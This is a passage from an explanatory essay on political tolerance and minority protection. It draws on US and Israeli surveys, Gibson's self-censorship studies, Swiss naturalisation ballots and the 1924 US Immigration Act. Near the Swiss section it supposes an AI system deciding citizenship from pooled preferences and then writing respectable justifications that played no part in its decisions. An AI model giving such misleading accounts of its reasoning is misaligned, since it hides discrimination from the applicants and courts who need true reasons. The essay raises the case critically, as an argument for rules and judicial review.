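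Public opinion did become more tolerant in the longer run. Davis compared Stouffer's answers with surveys from 1972 and 1973 and found that tolerant responses about communists and atheists had risen by an average of about 23 percentage points. About 13 of those points came from greater tolerance within every generation and at every level of education, so younger and better-educated citizens replacing their elders can't account for most of the change. Stouffer had expected people to become somewhat less tolerant as they aged, but many who would have silenced a communist in 1954 apparently no longer wanted to by the early 1970s.

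Officials can also help create the majority they need. When Stouffer's interviewers went out, the government had been publishing lists of subversive organisations for seven years, and congressional committees had been holding hearings for longer. This campaign may have produced some of the agreement he found. If so, a minority cannot rely on people disliking different groups, because a determined government may be able to turn them against the same one.

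### Israel, where targets were more concentrated

One episode in one country is weak evidence for a general theory, but Israel offers another test. Researchers have surveyed political tolerance there more often than anywhere except the United States, according to *Tolerance and threat revisited*. Sullivan and the Israeli political scientist Michal Shamir carried out the first large survey in 1980. In a 1983 comparison, they estimated the same model of individual tolerance in both countries and found very similar social and psychological processes, although political differences between the countries changed how much each influence mattered. This suggests that any difference in how much people in each country focus on the same target groups has more to do with politics than with temperament.

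Shamir and Sullivan (1985), in *Jews and Arabs in Israel*, found that both populations were generally intolerant and that their targets were highly concentrated. Arab respondents overwhelmingly chose Jewish right-wing groups, and Jewish respondents chose Arab left-wing groups. They call this "focused intolerance" and say it usually arose when people perceived an extreme threat. A strong belief in democracy and minority rights could reduce it, but they thought the conflict did little to encourage Israelis to apply those principles to it.

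The two sets of dislikes mirrored each other, but they didn't put their targets at equal risk. Arab citizens are about a fifth of Israel's population. In an electorate of 80 Jews and 20 Arabs, a restriction on an Arab group could pass with the votes of 51 Jews (64% of them) and no Arabs, while a restriction on a Jewish group would need 31 Jewish votes even if every Arab voter backed it. This is only an illustration, since Israel makes its laws in a multiparty parliament. The danger of focused intolerance therefore depends on whether the people who share it are numerous enough to act alone.

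*The Impact of Persistent Terrorism on Political Tolerance* (Peffley, Hutchison and Shamir, 2015) later tracked opinion among Israeli Jews as the level of violence changed between 1980 and 2011. Israel experienced about 1,500 terrorist attacks in that period. The study used 18 surveys that Shamir had conducted, according to the University of Kentucky (2016). Terrorism reduced tolerance much more among Israelis who identified with the political right, and they became more sensitive to it over time.

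In *Terrorism and Political Tolerance Toward "Fellow Travelers"*, Peffley, Hutchison and Shamir examined whether Israeli Jews would allow demonstrations by three groups that had not carried out the attacks: Arab political groups, Jewish left-wing groups and Arab citizens in general. Support for letting all three demonstrate fell sharply as attacks increased, but only people on the right became less tolerant. Respondents were always less tolerant of the Arab political groups they liked least than of Arab citizens, according to Reichman University's page of the same title.

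This resembles the way the Red Scare spread from communists to people with more distant connections to communism. Peffley and colleagues argue that public support then allowed right-wing governments to pass laws limiting the rights of Arab parties and Arab citizens. Public opinion may have permitted repression in the United States in the same way, though surveys of tolerance can't show that governments would have held back without public support. Peffley and colleagues also think leaders affect how people interpret an attack, and mention President George W. Bush's visit to a mosque a few days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to condemn violence against American Muslims.

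In recent surveys, Israelis' dislike seemed more spread out across groups. Hirsch-Hoefler, Elad-Strenger and Kretchner (2024), in *Political Extremism in Israel*, asked Israelis in five surveys between December 2021 and June 2023 which of about a dozen social groups they liked least. The table gives the range of answers across the surveys.

| Least-liked group | Israeli Jews | Arab citizens |
|---|---|---|
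| Arab citizens of Israel | 20–34% | – |
| Immigrants and refugees from Africa | 18–24% | 1–4% |
| Ultra-Orthodox Jews | 19–23% | 15–25% |
| Left-wingers | 13–15% | 2–4% |
| Jewish settlers | 6–8% | 33–42% |
| LGBT people | 4–7% | 20–24% |
| Right-wingers | 2–4% | 9–13% |

The list consists of broad social groups, several of which have little to do with the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, so these figures don't show that intolerance has become less focused since 1980. They also don't show the division between left and right among Jewish Israelis. Between 40% and 50% of those on the left named the ultra-Orthodox, while between 28% and 46% of those on the right named Arab citizens. As with American liberals and conservatives in 1978, many targets may reflect far fewer political camps.

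The surveys also suggest that targets can converge within months. In the winter of 2021–22, between 20% and 22% of Israeli Jews named Arab citizens as their least-liked group. A wave of attacks began in late March, and by May and June the share was 34%. Hirsch-Hoefler and colleagues think the attacks may explain the rise. By late October the share had returned to its winter level, so any lasting harm from the convergence would have depended on what officials did in the months between.

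## American surveys since 2005: many targets and less felt freedom

Intolerance can restrict people even when officials do nothing, because someone who expects neighbours or colleagues to be hostile may stop talking about politics. Gibson has argued since the 1990s that mass intolerance in the United States matters chiefly in this way, and that it affects more people when Americans dislike many different groups. If he is right, scattered intolerance may protect minorities from repressive laws but not from pressure to keep quiet. Newer surveys also raise doubts about how scattered Americans' targets still are, because many people now choose them along party lines.

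### Less felt freedom than in the McCarthy years

Gibson (2008), in *Intolerance and Political Repression in the United States*, compared Stouffer's 1954 survey with national surveys from 1987 and 2005. The Center for Democracy and Civil Society's *Civil Liberties, Human Rights, and Terrorism* (2008) reprints long extracts from the paper. The 2005 survey had 1,001 face-to-face interviews and a 40% response rate. In all three years, interviewers asked whether people in general felt as free to say what they thought as they used to, and whether the respondent did. In 1987 and 2005 they also asked whether the government would allow the respondent to criticise it in a speech, or to organise public meetings or protest marches against it.

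| Share who agreed | 1954 | 1987 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All people feel as free to say what they think as they used to | 56% | 53% | 43% |
| I feel as free to speak my mind as I used to | 85% | 79% | 76% |
| The government would allow me to make a critical speech | – | 65% | 69% |
| The government would allow me to organise public meetings | – | 55% | 59% |
| The government would allow me to organise protest marches | – | 59% | 67% |

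About a quarter of Americans in 2005 felt less free to speak their minds than they used to, compared with 13% in 1954. Growing fear of the government probably doesn't explain the decline in felt freedom since 1987, because slightly more people in 2005 than in 1987 thought the government would let them speak, meet and march. The improvement was larger among Black Americans. The share who thought the government would stop them from organising a public meeting fell from 64% in 1987 to about half in 2005. Even so, only 52% of all respondents in 2005 thought the government would allow all three activities, which Gibson considered remarkably few for an established democracy.

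Felt freedom can differ greatly from legal freedom. In 1954, 85% of Americans felt as free as they used to, even though loyalty boards were screening federal workers and Hollywood was blacklisting writers. By 2005, fewer people felt that way, although Gibson notes that loyalty oaths were no longer common and few people were losing their jobs over their political views. He suggests that the repression of the 1950s fell on a small political minority and had little effect on most other people.

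In answering the question about speaking one's mind, respondents also had to compare the present with their own past. Someone who had never felt free could truthfully answer "as free as I used to", so the answers are better evidence of whether people thought they had lost freedom than of how much freedom they had.

### Keeping quiet without a law

Gibson (1992), in *The Political Consequences of Intolerance*, had already proposed that ordinary people's intolerance could matter even if it had little influence on policy. In a national survey, he found that people who did not feel free to express themselves politically were more intolerant themselves and tended to have less varied peer groups and less tolerant spouses and communities. He concluded that mass intolerance creates a "culture of conformity" that seems to limit individual liberty.

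Someone who holds a view that people nearby dislike may keep quiet for fear of losing friends or standing. Others who share the view then hear it less often, think it is rarer than it is, and keep quiet too. Researchers call this kind of conformity a spiral of silence. Gibson writes in *Americans Are Self-Censoring at Record Rates* that it can arise spontaneously, without an oppressive government. It doesn't require a national majority either, since a hostile employer or a few close friends may be enough.

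This is why Gibson doubts that scattered intolerance is benign. Suppose a country of 1,000 people has five disliked groups, each with 50 sympathisers. If everyone's hostility is focused on group A, perhaps 45 of its sympathisers feel unfree, while the other groups' sympathisers all feel free. If the hostility is spread evenly, each group has fewer enemies, and perhaps only 20 of its sympathisers feel unfree. That makes 100 people in all, more than twice as many, even though no group faces a majority that wants to ban it. Stevens quotes Gibson's own version, in which some communists, some religious fundamentalists and some sympathisers of other groups do not feel free, and "the cumulative effect is more widespread feelings of lack of freedom".

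Counting people this way ignores how much each of them loses. The 45 people in the example may have lost their jobs, while the 100 may only avoid talking about politics at dinner. So Gibson's argument gives a reason to think that scattered intolerance does harm, but it doesn't show that the harm is as great as that from focused intolerance.

Gibson's evidence comes partly from comparing people who sympathised with different groups. According to Good Authority, more than 60% of those who sympathised with communists, militarists or radical Muslims felt constrained, compared with about 40% of those who sympathised with atheists, gay rights activists or supporters of abortion rights. More than half of those who sympathised with Christian fundamentalists felt constrained, although only 39% of Americans disliked fundamentalists. He concluded that intolerance among a minority of people is enough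 to make others fear for their freedom.

But about 80% of Americans disliked atheists, whose sympathisers were among those who felt freest. The number of people who dislike a group evidently doesn't determine how free its sympathisers feel. Gibson suggests that fundamentalists may have felt constrained because the government was frustrating their growing demands, for example over prayer in schools. If so, their answers reflect disappointment more than other people's intolerance.

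The direction of causation is also unclear. Across the ten groups, sympathisers' intolerance correlated with their sense of constraint at 0.65. Gibson suggests that people who feel silenced may find it easier to justify silencing others. Intolerant people may also assume that everyone else is as intolerant as they are.

### Self-censorship and hostility between the parties

Felt freedom has fallen much further since 2005. In a 2020 survey that repeated Stouffer's question, more than four in ten Americans did not feel free to express their views, about three times the share in the 1950s (Gibson and Sutherland 2023, *Keeping Your Mouth Shut*). Gibson and Sutherland treat these answers as a sign of self-censorship, which they define as deliberately withholding information from others when no formal obstacle exists (extract in The Volokh Conspiracy, *Keeping Your Mouth Shut*).

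Self-censorship rose along with affective polarisation, which is hostility towards people on the other political side. But Gibson and Sutherland found no relationship between self-censorship and levels of public opposition to civil liberties. This finding fits poorly with Gibson's earlier argument that people keep quiet because others are intolerant. They make few claims about causes but suggest that people may fear being cut off from friends, family and neighbours. People can end a friendship over politics without wanting to ban anything, so self-censorship may spread even as a society becomes more tolerant.

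*Reluctance to Speak Your Mind* (Gibson, 2025) compares surveys from 1987 and 2022. The share of Americans willing to express their views in all five settings that interviewers described fell from 72% to 24%, although the wording had changed slightly. The change was greatest among white Americans. In 1987, 13% of white and 23% of Black Americans were reluctant to express their views to co-workers. In 2022, 57% of white and 44% of Black Americans were worried about doing so.

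In both 1987 and 2020, people who were more hostile to the other side were no more likely to censor themselves. Gibson therefore thinks that self-censorship depends on how polarised a person's surroundings are, though he had no direct measure of this. He also assumes that people in a completely homogeneous community would have no reason to hold back. If so, some of the freedom Americans felt in 1954 may have come from agreeing with their neighbours.

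### Less scattered than first choices suggest

In 2005, interviewers also asked people which three groups they disliked most, from a list of ten to which they could add others. In a separate question, interviewers described a group that wanted to hold rallies in the respondent's community and said the authorities had decided to prohibit the rallies. They asked whether the respondent would support the ban.

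| Group | Named as most disliked | Named among the three most disliked | Would support a ban on rallies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ku Klux Klan | 44% | 71% | not asked |
| Nazis | 12% | 63% | not asked |
| Radical Muslims | 13% | 37% | 57% |
| Atheists | 6% | 21% | 47% |
| Communists | 4% | 20% | 54% |
| Christian fundamentalists ("religious" in the ban question) | 1% | 5% | 39% |

No majority agreed on a single most disliked group, but almost three quarters of respondents put the Klan among their three most disliked groups, and nearly two thirds put Nazis there. Gibson gives these results less weight because neither group was prominent in American politics, and he finds little agreement about the others. The median respondent rated another three groups at least as low as one of those three, and so disliked about six in all. If these dislikes overlap, majorities could dislike several of the same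 groups.

The question about bans shows the possible effects of such overlap more clearly. Only 4% of Americans disliked communists most, yet 54% would have supported a ban on their rallies. The ban was hypothetical but described as already imposed by the authorities, so the question tested whether the public would resist repression that officials had started. Most people would not have resisted a ban on rallies by communists or radical Muslims. About a third would have tolerated none of the four groups' rallies, and 29% would have tolerated all four.

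Atheists had more defenders. Since about 80% of Americans disliked them and 49% would have opposed the ban, at least 28% must have disliked atheists but opposed the ban. These people were tolerant in the strict sense, and their opposition kept a large majority from supporting the ban.

Widespread dislike of the Klan has not led to a general ban on racist speech. Chong, Citrin and Levy (2022), in *The Realignment of Political Tolerance in the United States*, note that the Supreme Court has consistently refused to exempt hate speech from the First Amendment's protection of free speech. So the Klan's right to speak depends partly on judges who need not follow public opinion. This safeguard resembles the will independent of the majority that Madison thought precarious.

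### The realignment over offensive speech

Chong, Citrin and Levy used the General Social Survey to compare tolerance of racists, militarists and left-wing speakers (communists and atheists) from 1976 to 2018. Until about 1990, tolerance of all three groups rose together. Tolerance of racists then stopped rising and by the early 2000s had begun to fall, while tolerance of the others kept rising. By 2018, on a scale from 0 to 1, tolerance of racists was 0.17 lower than tolerance of militarists and 0.20 lower than tolerance of left-wing speakers.

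Young people, college graduates and liberals used to be the most tolerant of racist and other unpopular speech. By 2018, young people were less tolerant of racists than older people were, liberals were no more tolerant of them than conservatives were, and graduates were only slightly more tolerant of them than non-graduates. Chong, Citrin and Levy think these groups had heard more of the argument that speech demeaning minorities undermines equality, and were readier to accept it. They did not directly measure who had heard the argument, but inferred this explanation from which groups changed.

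They also ran a national experiment in 2021, giving people different versions of the same questions. For example, some people judged whether a humour magazine should lose its mailing privileges for ridiculing Black people, women or other minorities, while others judged a magazine that ridiculed military veterans or people who warn about climate change. Liberals were almost equally tolerant of left-wing speech and of right-wing speech that did not concern minorities, but much less tolerant of speech that offended minorities. Conservatives were much less tolerant of left-wing speech than of either kind of right-wing speech.

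The objection to offensive speech can extend well beyond the Klan. In surveys, Chong, Citrin and Levy asked registered voters in California whether a university should let various speakers appear. They classed some of the speakers' views as moderate, including one speaker's criticism of affirmative action in university admissions. No more than 61% of respondents would have allowed any one of these moderate speakers. A society that would stop such a speaker has many more potential targets than one that objects only to racist organisations.

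Mutz doubts that Americans treat racist speech as a special case. She found that Democrats were less tolerant than independents whether or not the group they liked least was racist, and suggests that intolerance of racists may have spread to other groups. The two studies may still be compatible, because Democrats may think that some groups Mutz classed as non-racist demean women or other minorities.

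### Two parties with different targets

Mutz's surveys also show how closely targets follow party lines. She offered respondents nine left-leaning and nine right-leaning groups. In October 2022, 92% of Democrats chose a group on the right and 65% chose a racist group. Republicans agreed less, with 59% choosing a group on the left and 30% choosing a racist group. Among all respondents, 72% chose a group on the right and half chose a racist group.

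To measure how scattered the choices were, Mutz calculated their entropy:

entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Here *p* is the share of people choosing each group, with all racist groups counted as one. If everyone chooses the same group, the entropy is zero. Raising *e* to the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally popular targets. Democrats' entropy of 1.37 corresponds to about four targets, independents' 1.80 to about six and Republicans' 2.09 to about eight. So Democrats come closer than Republicans to sharing a short list of targets.

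Many people seem to object to a whole side of politics more than to one particular group. Among the 2,233 people who answered all four of Mutz's surveys between February 2020 and October 2022, 44% chose the same target every time, but 71% always chose a target on the same side. Someone who switches from one right-wing group to another may still object to the first.

Most Americans still support free speech in the abstract. In Verasight's *Nearly eight in ten say people should be free to speak* (2025), 78% said people should be able to express themselves and organise freely in politics, and only 2% disagreed. They differ over when to limit that freedom. More in Common's *How Americans View Free Speech* reports that in 2020, 66% of Democrats thought the government should limit the freedom of people who pose a threat of violence, while 67% of Republicans thought free speech was unconditional.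 But Republicans do not always apply this principle. The Argument found that Trump voters were significantly less likely than Harris voters to think professors should be allowed to publicly support a presidential candidate.

Democrats and Republicans also disagree about who is dangerous. In PRRI's *Political Violence in America* (2026), 73% of Democrats held right-wing groups most responsible for political violence, and 72% of Republicans held left-wing groups most responsible. Perceived threat strongly predicts intolerance, so these views give each party's supporters a reason to restrict groups on the other side, although the survey answers don't show whose rights they would restrict.

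Felt freedom now also differs by party. In YouGov's *Freedom of Speech* (2025), 87% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans said in September 2025 that free speech had become more restricted during Donald Trump's second term. A gap this wide suggests that people's answers depend partly on whether their party is in power, which is another reason not to treat felt freedom as a measure of repression.

College students may be reaching agreement in the other direction, by opposing speakers from both sides. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), which campaigns for free speech, asks them about six controversial speakers, three conservative and three liberal. In FIRE's *2026 College Free Speech Rankings* (2025), for the first time, a majority opposed letting each of the six speak. Conservative students were increasingly joining liberal ones in supporting censorship. There could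 not have been majorities against all six if each student had opposed only the other side's speakers, so some students must have opposed speakers from both sides.

The next year's results were more mixed. College Pulse's *The 2027 College Free Speech Rankings Are Here* (2026) reports over 63,000 undergraduate responses. News From The States reports that the national score for campus speech reached 61.4 out of 100, a seven-year high. But the score combines political tolerance with other measures, such as how comfortable students feel expressing ideas. In Florida, political tolerance declined while the other five components improved.

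### Whether two hostile parties still protect minorities

Most intolerant Americans do not share a single target, although racist groups come close to being one, so their intolerance is not focused in the strict sense. But two hostile parties protect minorities less well than many small factions would, because a party that wins an election may be able to restrict several groups its supporters dislike.

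Party identification alone may exaggerate this danger. YouGov weighted its 2025 sample to be 31% Democratic and 32% Republican, so neither party's supporters could win a national vote without other people's votes. In a legislature, however, a party may need much less public support. If it has 52 of 100 seats and its members always vote together, 27 of them can commit the party to a ban that the other 73 legislators would reject in a free vote.

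Still, a target may be safer in a divided country if one party likes it. Conservative politicians have a reason to defend a conservative group, whereas people who just dislike some other group more may not bother. Even a party out of power may deter a ban if it is likely to win the next election and could retaliate. Groups that both parties dislike don't have this protection. In Mutz's surveys, Democrats, Republicans and independents all chose racist groups most often as the group they disliked most.

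Mutz considers this kind of pluralistic intolerance "precisely the problem". With Democrats intolerant of the right and Republicans intolerant of the left, she sees no prominent politicians whom the public would trust to defend free expression for everyone.

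## Swiss citizenship ballots: direct votes on disliked applicants

Survey answers have no direct consequences, so they are weak evidence of what people would do with real power over a minority. Until 2003, residents of some Swiss municipalities voted in secret on whether individual immigrants should become citizens, and a simple majority could reject any applicant. Voters treated similar applicants very differently depending on where they came from. After the courts intervened and elected councils took over the decision, many more immigrants became Swiss.

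### How the ballots worked

Nobody can become Swiss without becoming a citizen of a municipality, so each municipality in effect decides who gets a passport. Hainmueller and Hangartner (2013), in *Who Gets a Swiss Passport?*, describe how 44 municipalities did this by secret ballot:

1. An immigrant who had lived in Switzerland for 12 years applied. Federal and cantonal authorities checked basic requirements, such as a clean criminal record.
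2. Local officials interviewed the applicant and assessed his or her language skills and integration.
3. The municipality sent voters a leaflet describing each applicant, typically including country of origin, job and years in Switzerland.
4. Residents voted yes or no on each applicant separately. Nobody had to give a reason.

The applications usually appeared alongside unrelated local and national questions, which were the main reason people voted. Average turnout was about 40%, so 21 of every 100 registered voters could be enough to refuse someone.

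Emmen, a suburb of Lucerne, became the best-known case. On 12 March 2000, its residents voted on 23 applications. They accepted all four from Italians and refused all 16 from people of Yugoslav origin, as well as those from a Turkish family, a Hungarian man and a Polish-Dutch family. Some of the refused applicants appealed, and the Swiss Federal Supreme Court (2003) found that the voters had discriminated by origin. Length of residence could not explain the result. Voters accepted an Italian born in Switzerland in 1980 but refused two applicants of Yugoslav origin born in Lucerne in 1979 and 1981. They also refused the Hungarian, who had lived in Switzerland longer than any other applicant.

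On the same day, the Swiss Federal Supreme Court (2003) blocked a proposal to introduce such ballots in Zurich. It reasoned that voters who decide on an individual's legal status act as a public authority, so the constitution's ban on discrimination binds them too. A refused applicant is entitled to reasons, which a secret ballot can't supply, because without them neither the applicant nor a court can tell whether the refusal was lawful.

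The court considered letting officials work out the voters' reasons afterwards. It rejected this because voters may refuse the same person for many different reasons, so the officials would be guessing. Reasons written later by someone else also don't make voters check their own thinking. Another suggestion was to leave origin and similar details out of the leaflets. The court replied that this might mean removing even names, and that voters would then know too little to judge anyone. It did not object to popular votes on general laws, including the law that sets the conditions for citizenship.

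### Whom the voters refused

Hainmueller and Hangartner collected the leaflets and results of 2,429 of these votes, held between 1970 and 2003. Because they had the descriptions voters had received, they could compare applicants whose descriptions differed only in origin. They estimated how each trait changed the share of "no" votes, comparing applicants within the same municipality and adjusting for changes from decade to decade. The average "no" share was 37%, and voters rejected 24% of applicants.

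| Applicant's trait | Change in "no" votes, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| From the former Yugoslavia | +14.6 |
| From Turkey | +13.3 |
| From elsewhere in central or eastern Europe | +6.2 |
| From an Asian country | +3.3 |
| From southern Europe | −1.4 (not significant) |
| Had been unemployed | +5.6 |
| High-skilled rather than low-skilled job | −2.6 |
| Born in Switzerland | −2.1 |
| Ten more years in Switzerland | −1.8 |
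| Excellent rather than sufficient language skills | −1.1 (not significant) |

Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were about 30 percentage points more likely to be refused than similar applicants from richer countries in northern and western Europe. Being born in Switzerland offset only a small part of this disadvantage, and speaking the local dialect perfectly made no significant difference.

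Some voters may have known applicants personally or heard gossip that wasn't in the leaflets. But personal knowledge should matter less in larger towns, and the penalties there were about the same.

Dislike explains only part of the penalty. Some voters may have used origin to guess how well an applicant had integrated. If so, good credentials should have helped applicants from distrusted groups most, and a high-skilled job did reduce the "no" vote by about 5 points for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants but made no difference for those from richer countries. Hainmueller and Hangartner attribute about 40% of the penalty to such guesswork and 60% to hostility. The split is rough, since voters may have valued skilled applicants for other reasons, such as the taxes they would pay. The evidence for hostility is fairly strong, though, because the penalty was 3 to 10 points in the municipalities that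 had been friendliest to immigration in a 1982 referendum and 20 to 30 points in the most hostile.

The main target also changed. The penalty for Yugoslav applicants rose from about 6 points in the 1970s and 1980s to about 18 in 2000–2003, after their share of the immigrant population had grown quickly. Southern Europeans, whose share was shrinking, went from no clear disadvantage to an advantage of about 4 points over applicants from richer countries.

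In a 2008 poll, 88% of Swiss voters agreed that citizenship decisions should be free of discrimination by origin. The poll was national, but the 44 municipalities were, if anything, slightly less hostile to immigration than the rest of the country. So the voting was less tolerant than the attitudes people reported, the reverse of the gap Gibson described.

### Moving the decision to elected councils

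Most Swiss municipalities had also let citizens decide, but by a show of hands at a public meeting. After a further ruling in 2004 and new cantonal laws, about 600 municipalities had to transfer the decision to their elected councils. This let Hainmueller and Hangartner, in *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?* (2019), compare the same places before and after. They used data on about 1,400 municipalities from 1991 to 2009 and estimated, in its simplest form:

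naturalisation rate = municipality effect + year effect + β × direct vote + error

The naturalisation rate is the percentage of eligible foreigners who became citizens in a year. The municipality effect accounts for lasting differences between places, and the year effect accounts for changes across the whole country, so β measures the effect of letting citizens rather than councils decide. It was −1.22 percentage points. Since the average rate under direct votes was 2%, moving the decision to councils raised the rate by about 60% (95% confidence interval 44% to 79%).

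A sudden improvement in the applicants can't easily explain this. Applications took three to five years to reach a vote, so the people the first councils judged had applied long before anyone knew about the change. Citizenship also didn't become easier to get in general, since the naturalisation rate didn't change for immigrants married to Swiss citizens, who could use a separate federal procedure.

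Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia gained most, while southern Europeans gained little or nothing. The change made a large difference in municipalities where many people voted for the anti-immigration Swiss People's Party and almost none where few did.

Hainmueller and Hangartner think the councillors were about as prejudiced as their voters, because the party's share of council seats closely followed its share of the local vote. They attribute the increase to councillors having to state their grounds for a refusal, knowing that a court might review them. Of 37 municipal secretaries who offered an explanation, 25 said that the duty to justify refusals played a major role. One said that politicians "cannot vote against Yugoslavian applicants on principle".

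Another test is less convincing than it looks. In the cantons of Bern and Zurich, councils naturalised more people in the year after a high number of successful appeals (an estimated effect of 2.42 percentage points), while citizens voting directly showed no clear reaction (0.86 points). But with only 79 yearly observations of direct votes, from 35 municipalities, the difference between the two estimates could easily be chance.

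The increase was about 80% where councils replaced secret ballots and 72% where they replaced public meetings, at which people usually voted in front of their neighbours, so secrecy alone was not the problem. Being seen to refuse someone apparently restrained voters much less than having to defend the refusal would have. But the switch changed other things too. Councils are small, their members know who is responsible, and they deal with applications regularly. The study provides evidence that the duty to give reasons is an important part of the explanation, but it can't separate that duty from the threat of judicial review, and one may not work without the other.

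The protection came from judges. In 2008, the Swiss People's Party asked voters to remove it by amending the constitution to let municipalities decide citizenship applications as they liked, with no right of appeal, but 64% voted against. Emmen's residents had already voted two to one to hand these decisions to a commission, according to Hirter's *Restriction de la procédure de naturalisation dans les communes*. Even the local branch of the Swiss People's Party supported the change. Many people will apparently accept a limit on their own power to discriminate when they vote on it as a general rule.

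### American votes on minority rights

Voters in many US states decide on laws that affect whole groups, though not on individual immigrants. Gamble (1997), in *Putting Civil-Rights to a Popular Vote*, studied more than three decades of such votes and argued that direct democracy promotes majority tyranny because it lacks the filters of representative government. According to *Do Popular Votes on Rights Create Animosity Toward Minorities?*, her main evidence was that initiatives restricting minorities' civil rights passed much more often than other initiatives.

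Later research found more mixed results. Hajnal and Louch's *Are There Winners and Losers* found that outcomes in California depended on the subject. Latinos and Asian Americans were considerably less likely than whites to be on the winning side of initiatives about race and ethnicity, such as those on illegal immigration, affirmative action and bilingual education, but this was an exception to the general pattern. A supermajority requirement would help minorities block hostile measures, but Hajnal and Louch warn that it would also make it harder for them to pass their own.

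Counting defeats also doesn't show that a legislature would have done better. The economist John Matsusaka, whom Hainmueller and Hangartner quote, points out that legislatures passed almost all of the South's segregation laws, and that elected representatives interned Japanese Americans during the Second World War. The Red Scare supports his point, since leaders may have done more than the public to bring about repression. The Swiss studies are stronger evidence because the same places made the same kind of decision under both systems. But Swiss councillors applied existing law to individuals, subject to court review. Legislators writing a new law usually have no comparable duty to justify it to the people it harms.

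A popular vote may also create some of the hostility it records. Donovan used surveys from before and after the 2004 campaigns for state bans on same-sex marriage, and argues that promoting such measures can stigmatise the minority (*Campaigns for ballot initiatives on minority rights may increase animosity towards these groups*). Something similar may have happened in Emmen, where a leaflet before the vote urged residents to refuse any more "Jugos". If campaigns lead people to dislike the same group, a society that often votes on minorities can't count on its dislikes staying spread across different groups.

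### Why scattered dislikes protected applicants less

In the earlier example of 100 citizens and five groups, separate votes kept everyone safe. The Swiss ballots were also separate votes, but they removed much of the effort that normally keeps mild dislikes out of politics. Suppose 20 of 100 residents like an applicant's group least and another 35 find it slightly objectionable. To get a law passed against the group, the 20 would have to organise a campaign and persuade the 35 to care. A citizenship ballot already puts the question to all of them, and refusing is as easy as accepting, so the applicant loses by 55 to 45. If the same numbers hold for all five groups, applicants from every group lose, even though only 20 people like each group least.

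The requirement for a majority still gave some protection. Applicants from Asian countries received a "no" share about 3 percentage points higher than those from richer European countries, but voters were no more likely to refuse them, because the extra votes rarely decided the outcome. Larger gaps did lead to more refusals. Hainmueller and Hangartner didn't ask voters which groups they liked least, so their data don't measure how scattered the dislikes were. The result in Emmen looks more like focused intolerance of people from one region. Scattered dislikes offer no protection in that situation, but a duty to give reasons still can.

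An AI system that carried out residents' preferences directly would resemble the ballots more than the councils. It could predict what each resident thought of each applicant, so nobody would have to vote. Its decisions would depend heavily on which preferences its developer collected. A system that learned from the ballots would treat origin as more important than anything else in the leaflet, while one that learned from answers to the 2008 poll would ignore it.

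A single AI system wouldn't necessarily be harsher than the voters were. The average "no" vote was 58% in the municipality of Wangen and 12% in Stansstad, which is about the same size. If the two had voted together on the same applicants, each at its average rate, the combined "no" vote would have been 35% and the applicants would have succeeded. One system for the whole country could protect people whom only their neighbours dislike, as Madison hoped a large republic would, but not people whom most of the country dislikes.

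Requiring the AI system to explain its refusals would not be enough to protect disliked applicants. It could refuse someone because of pooled preferences and then write a respectable justification that played no part in the decision. The Swiss court found the same defect in reasons that officials wrote after a ballot. The councils worked under a law that listed the allowed grounds, and refused applicants could appeal to a court that could overturn the decision. For its explanations to protect applicants, an AI system would need similar rules and a similar court.

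## The US Immigration Act of 1924: two exclusions in one law

Swiss voters decided on one applicant at a time, but a legislature can restrict several groups with one law. The US Immigration Act of 1924 sharply cut immigration from southern and eastern Europe and barred almost all immigration from Japan. The voting record mostly contradicts the idea that the Act was a case of logrolling, in which factions support each other's measures to pass what none could pass alone. Different people had campaigned hardest for the two exclusions, but each exclusion won its own majority in the Senate, and the supporters of the European quotas probably didn't need the Pacific coast's votes. Still, logrolling can in principle remove the protection that minorities get when people disagree about whom to repress, and some ways of building an AI system would have the same effect.

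### Quotas for Europeans and a bar on the Japanese

A temporary law of 1921 had given each European nationality a yearly quota equal to 3% of the immigrants of that nationality living in the United States in 1910. The 1924 Act lowered the share to 2% and used the 1890 census instead. Immigrants before 1890 had generally come from northern and western Europe, so using the older census reduced the quotas for southern and eastern Europeans much more (Yuill, 2021, *America must remain American*). The table gives estimates that Adolph Sabath, an Illinois congressman who opposed the bill, presented to the House (Congressional Record, 1924).

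| Country | Quota under the 1921 law | Quota using the 1890 census | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain and Ireland | 77,342 | 62,458 | 19% |
| Sweden | 20,042 | 9,561 | 52% |
| Czechoslovakia | 14,357 | 1,813 | 87% |
| Italy | 42,057 | 3,889 | 91% |
| Hungary | 5,747 | 488 | 92% |
| All countries | 357,801 | 161,990 | 55% |

The Act's exclusion clause barred any "alien ineligible to citizenship", with exceptions for students, ministers of religion and a few others. Only white people and people of African descent could be naturalised, and the Supreme Court had ruled in 1922 that Japanese people were not white. The clause did not name Japan, but Japan was the main country it affected, because earlier laws had barred Chinese labourers since 1882 and people from much of the rest of Asia since 1917. Until 1924, Japan had limited emigration itself under an informal understanding of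 1907–08 called the Gentlemen's Agreement.

The Japanese ambassador, Masanao Hanihara, calculated that giving Japan a quota would admit only 146 more immigrants a year. The two sides were arguing mainly about whether American law should treat the Japanese as a race that could never belong.

### How the bill passed

The two exclusions, European quotas and a bar on the Japanese, initially had different support. Albert Johnson, a Republican from Washington State who chaired the House immigration committee, wanted both. David Reed, a Republican from Pennsylvania who led work on the bill in the Senate, wanted the quotas but at first opposed the bar because he feared insulting Japan. The Senate's immigration committee unanimously rejected the bar.

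On 10 April, Hanihara sent the secretary of state a letter of protest that warned of "grave consequences". Many in Congress and the press took the phrase as a threat. Reed announced that he now felt compelled to vote for exclusion. Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican leader in the Senate, said he would never let a foreign power "by threat or compliment" tell Congress how to legislate, according to Time's *National Affairs*. Within days, the Senate voted 76 to 2 against keeping the Gentlemen's Agreement.

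The choice of census was more controversial. Voteview's *68th Congress > Senate > Vote 87*, an entry in a database of congressional votes, records that senators chose the 1890 census over the 1910 one by 47 to 32.

| Date in 1924 | Decision | Votes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 April | House passes its bill, with both exclusions | 323–71 | Voteview |
| 14 April | Senate refuses to keep the Gentlemen's Agreement | 76–2 | Time |
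| Mid-April | Senate reaffirms Japanese exclusion | 71–4 | Time |
| 17 April | Senate chooses the 1890 census | 47–32 | Voteview |
| 18 April | Senate passes its bill | 62–6 | Voteview |
| 15 May | House accepts the final text | 308–62 | Voteview |
| 15 May | Senate accepts the final text | 69–9 | Voteview |

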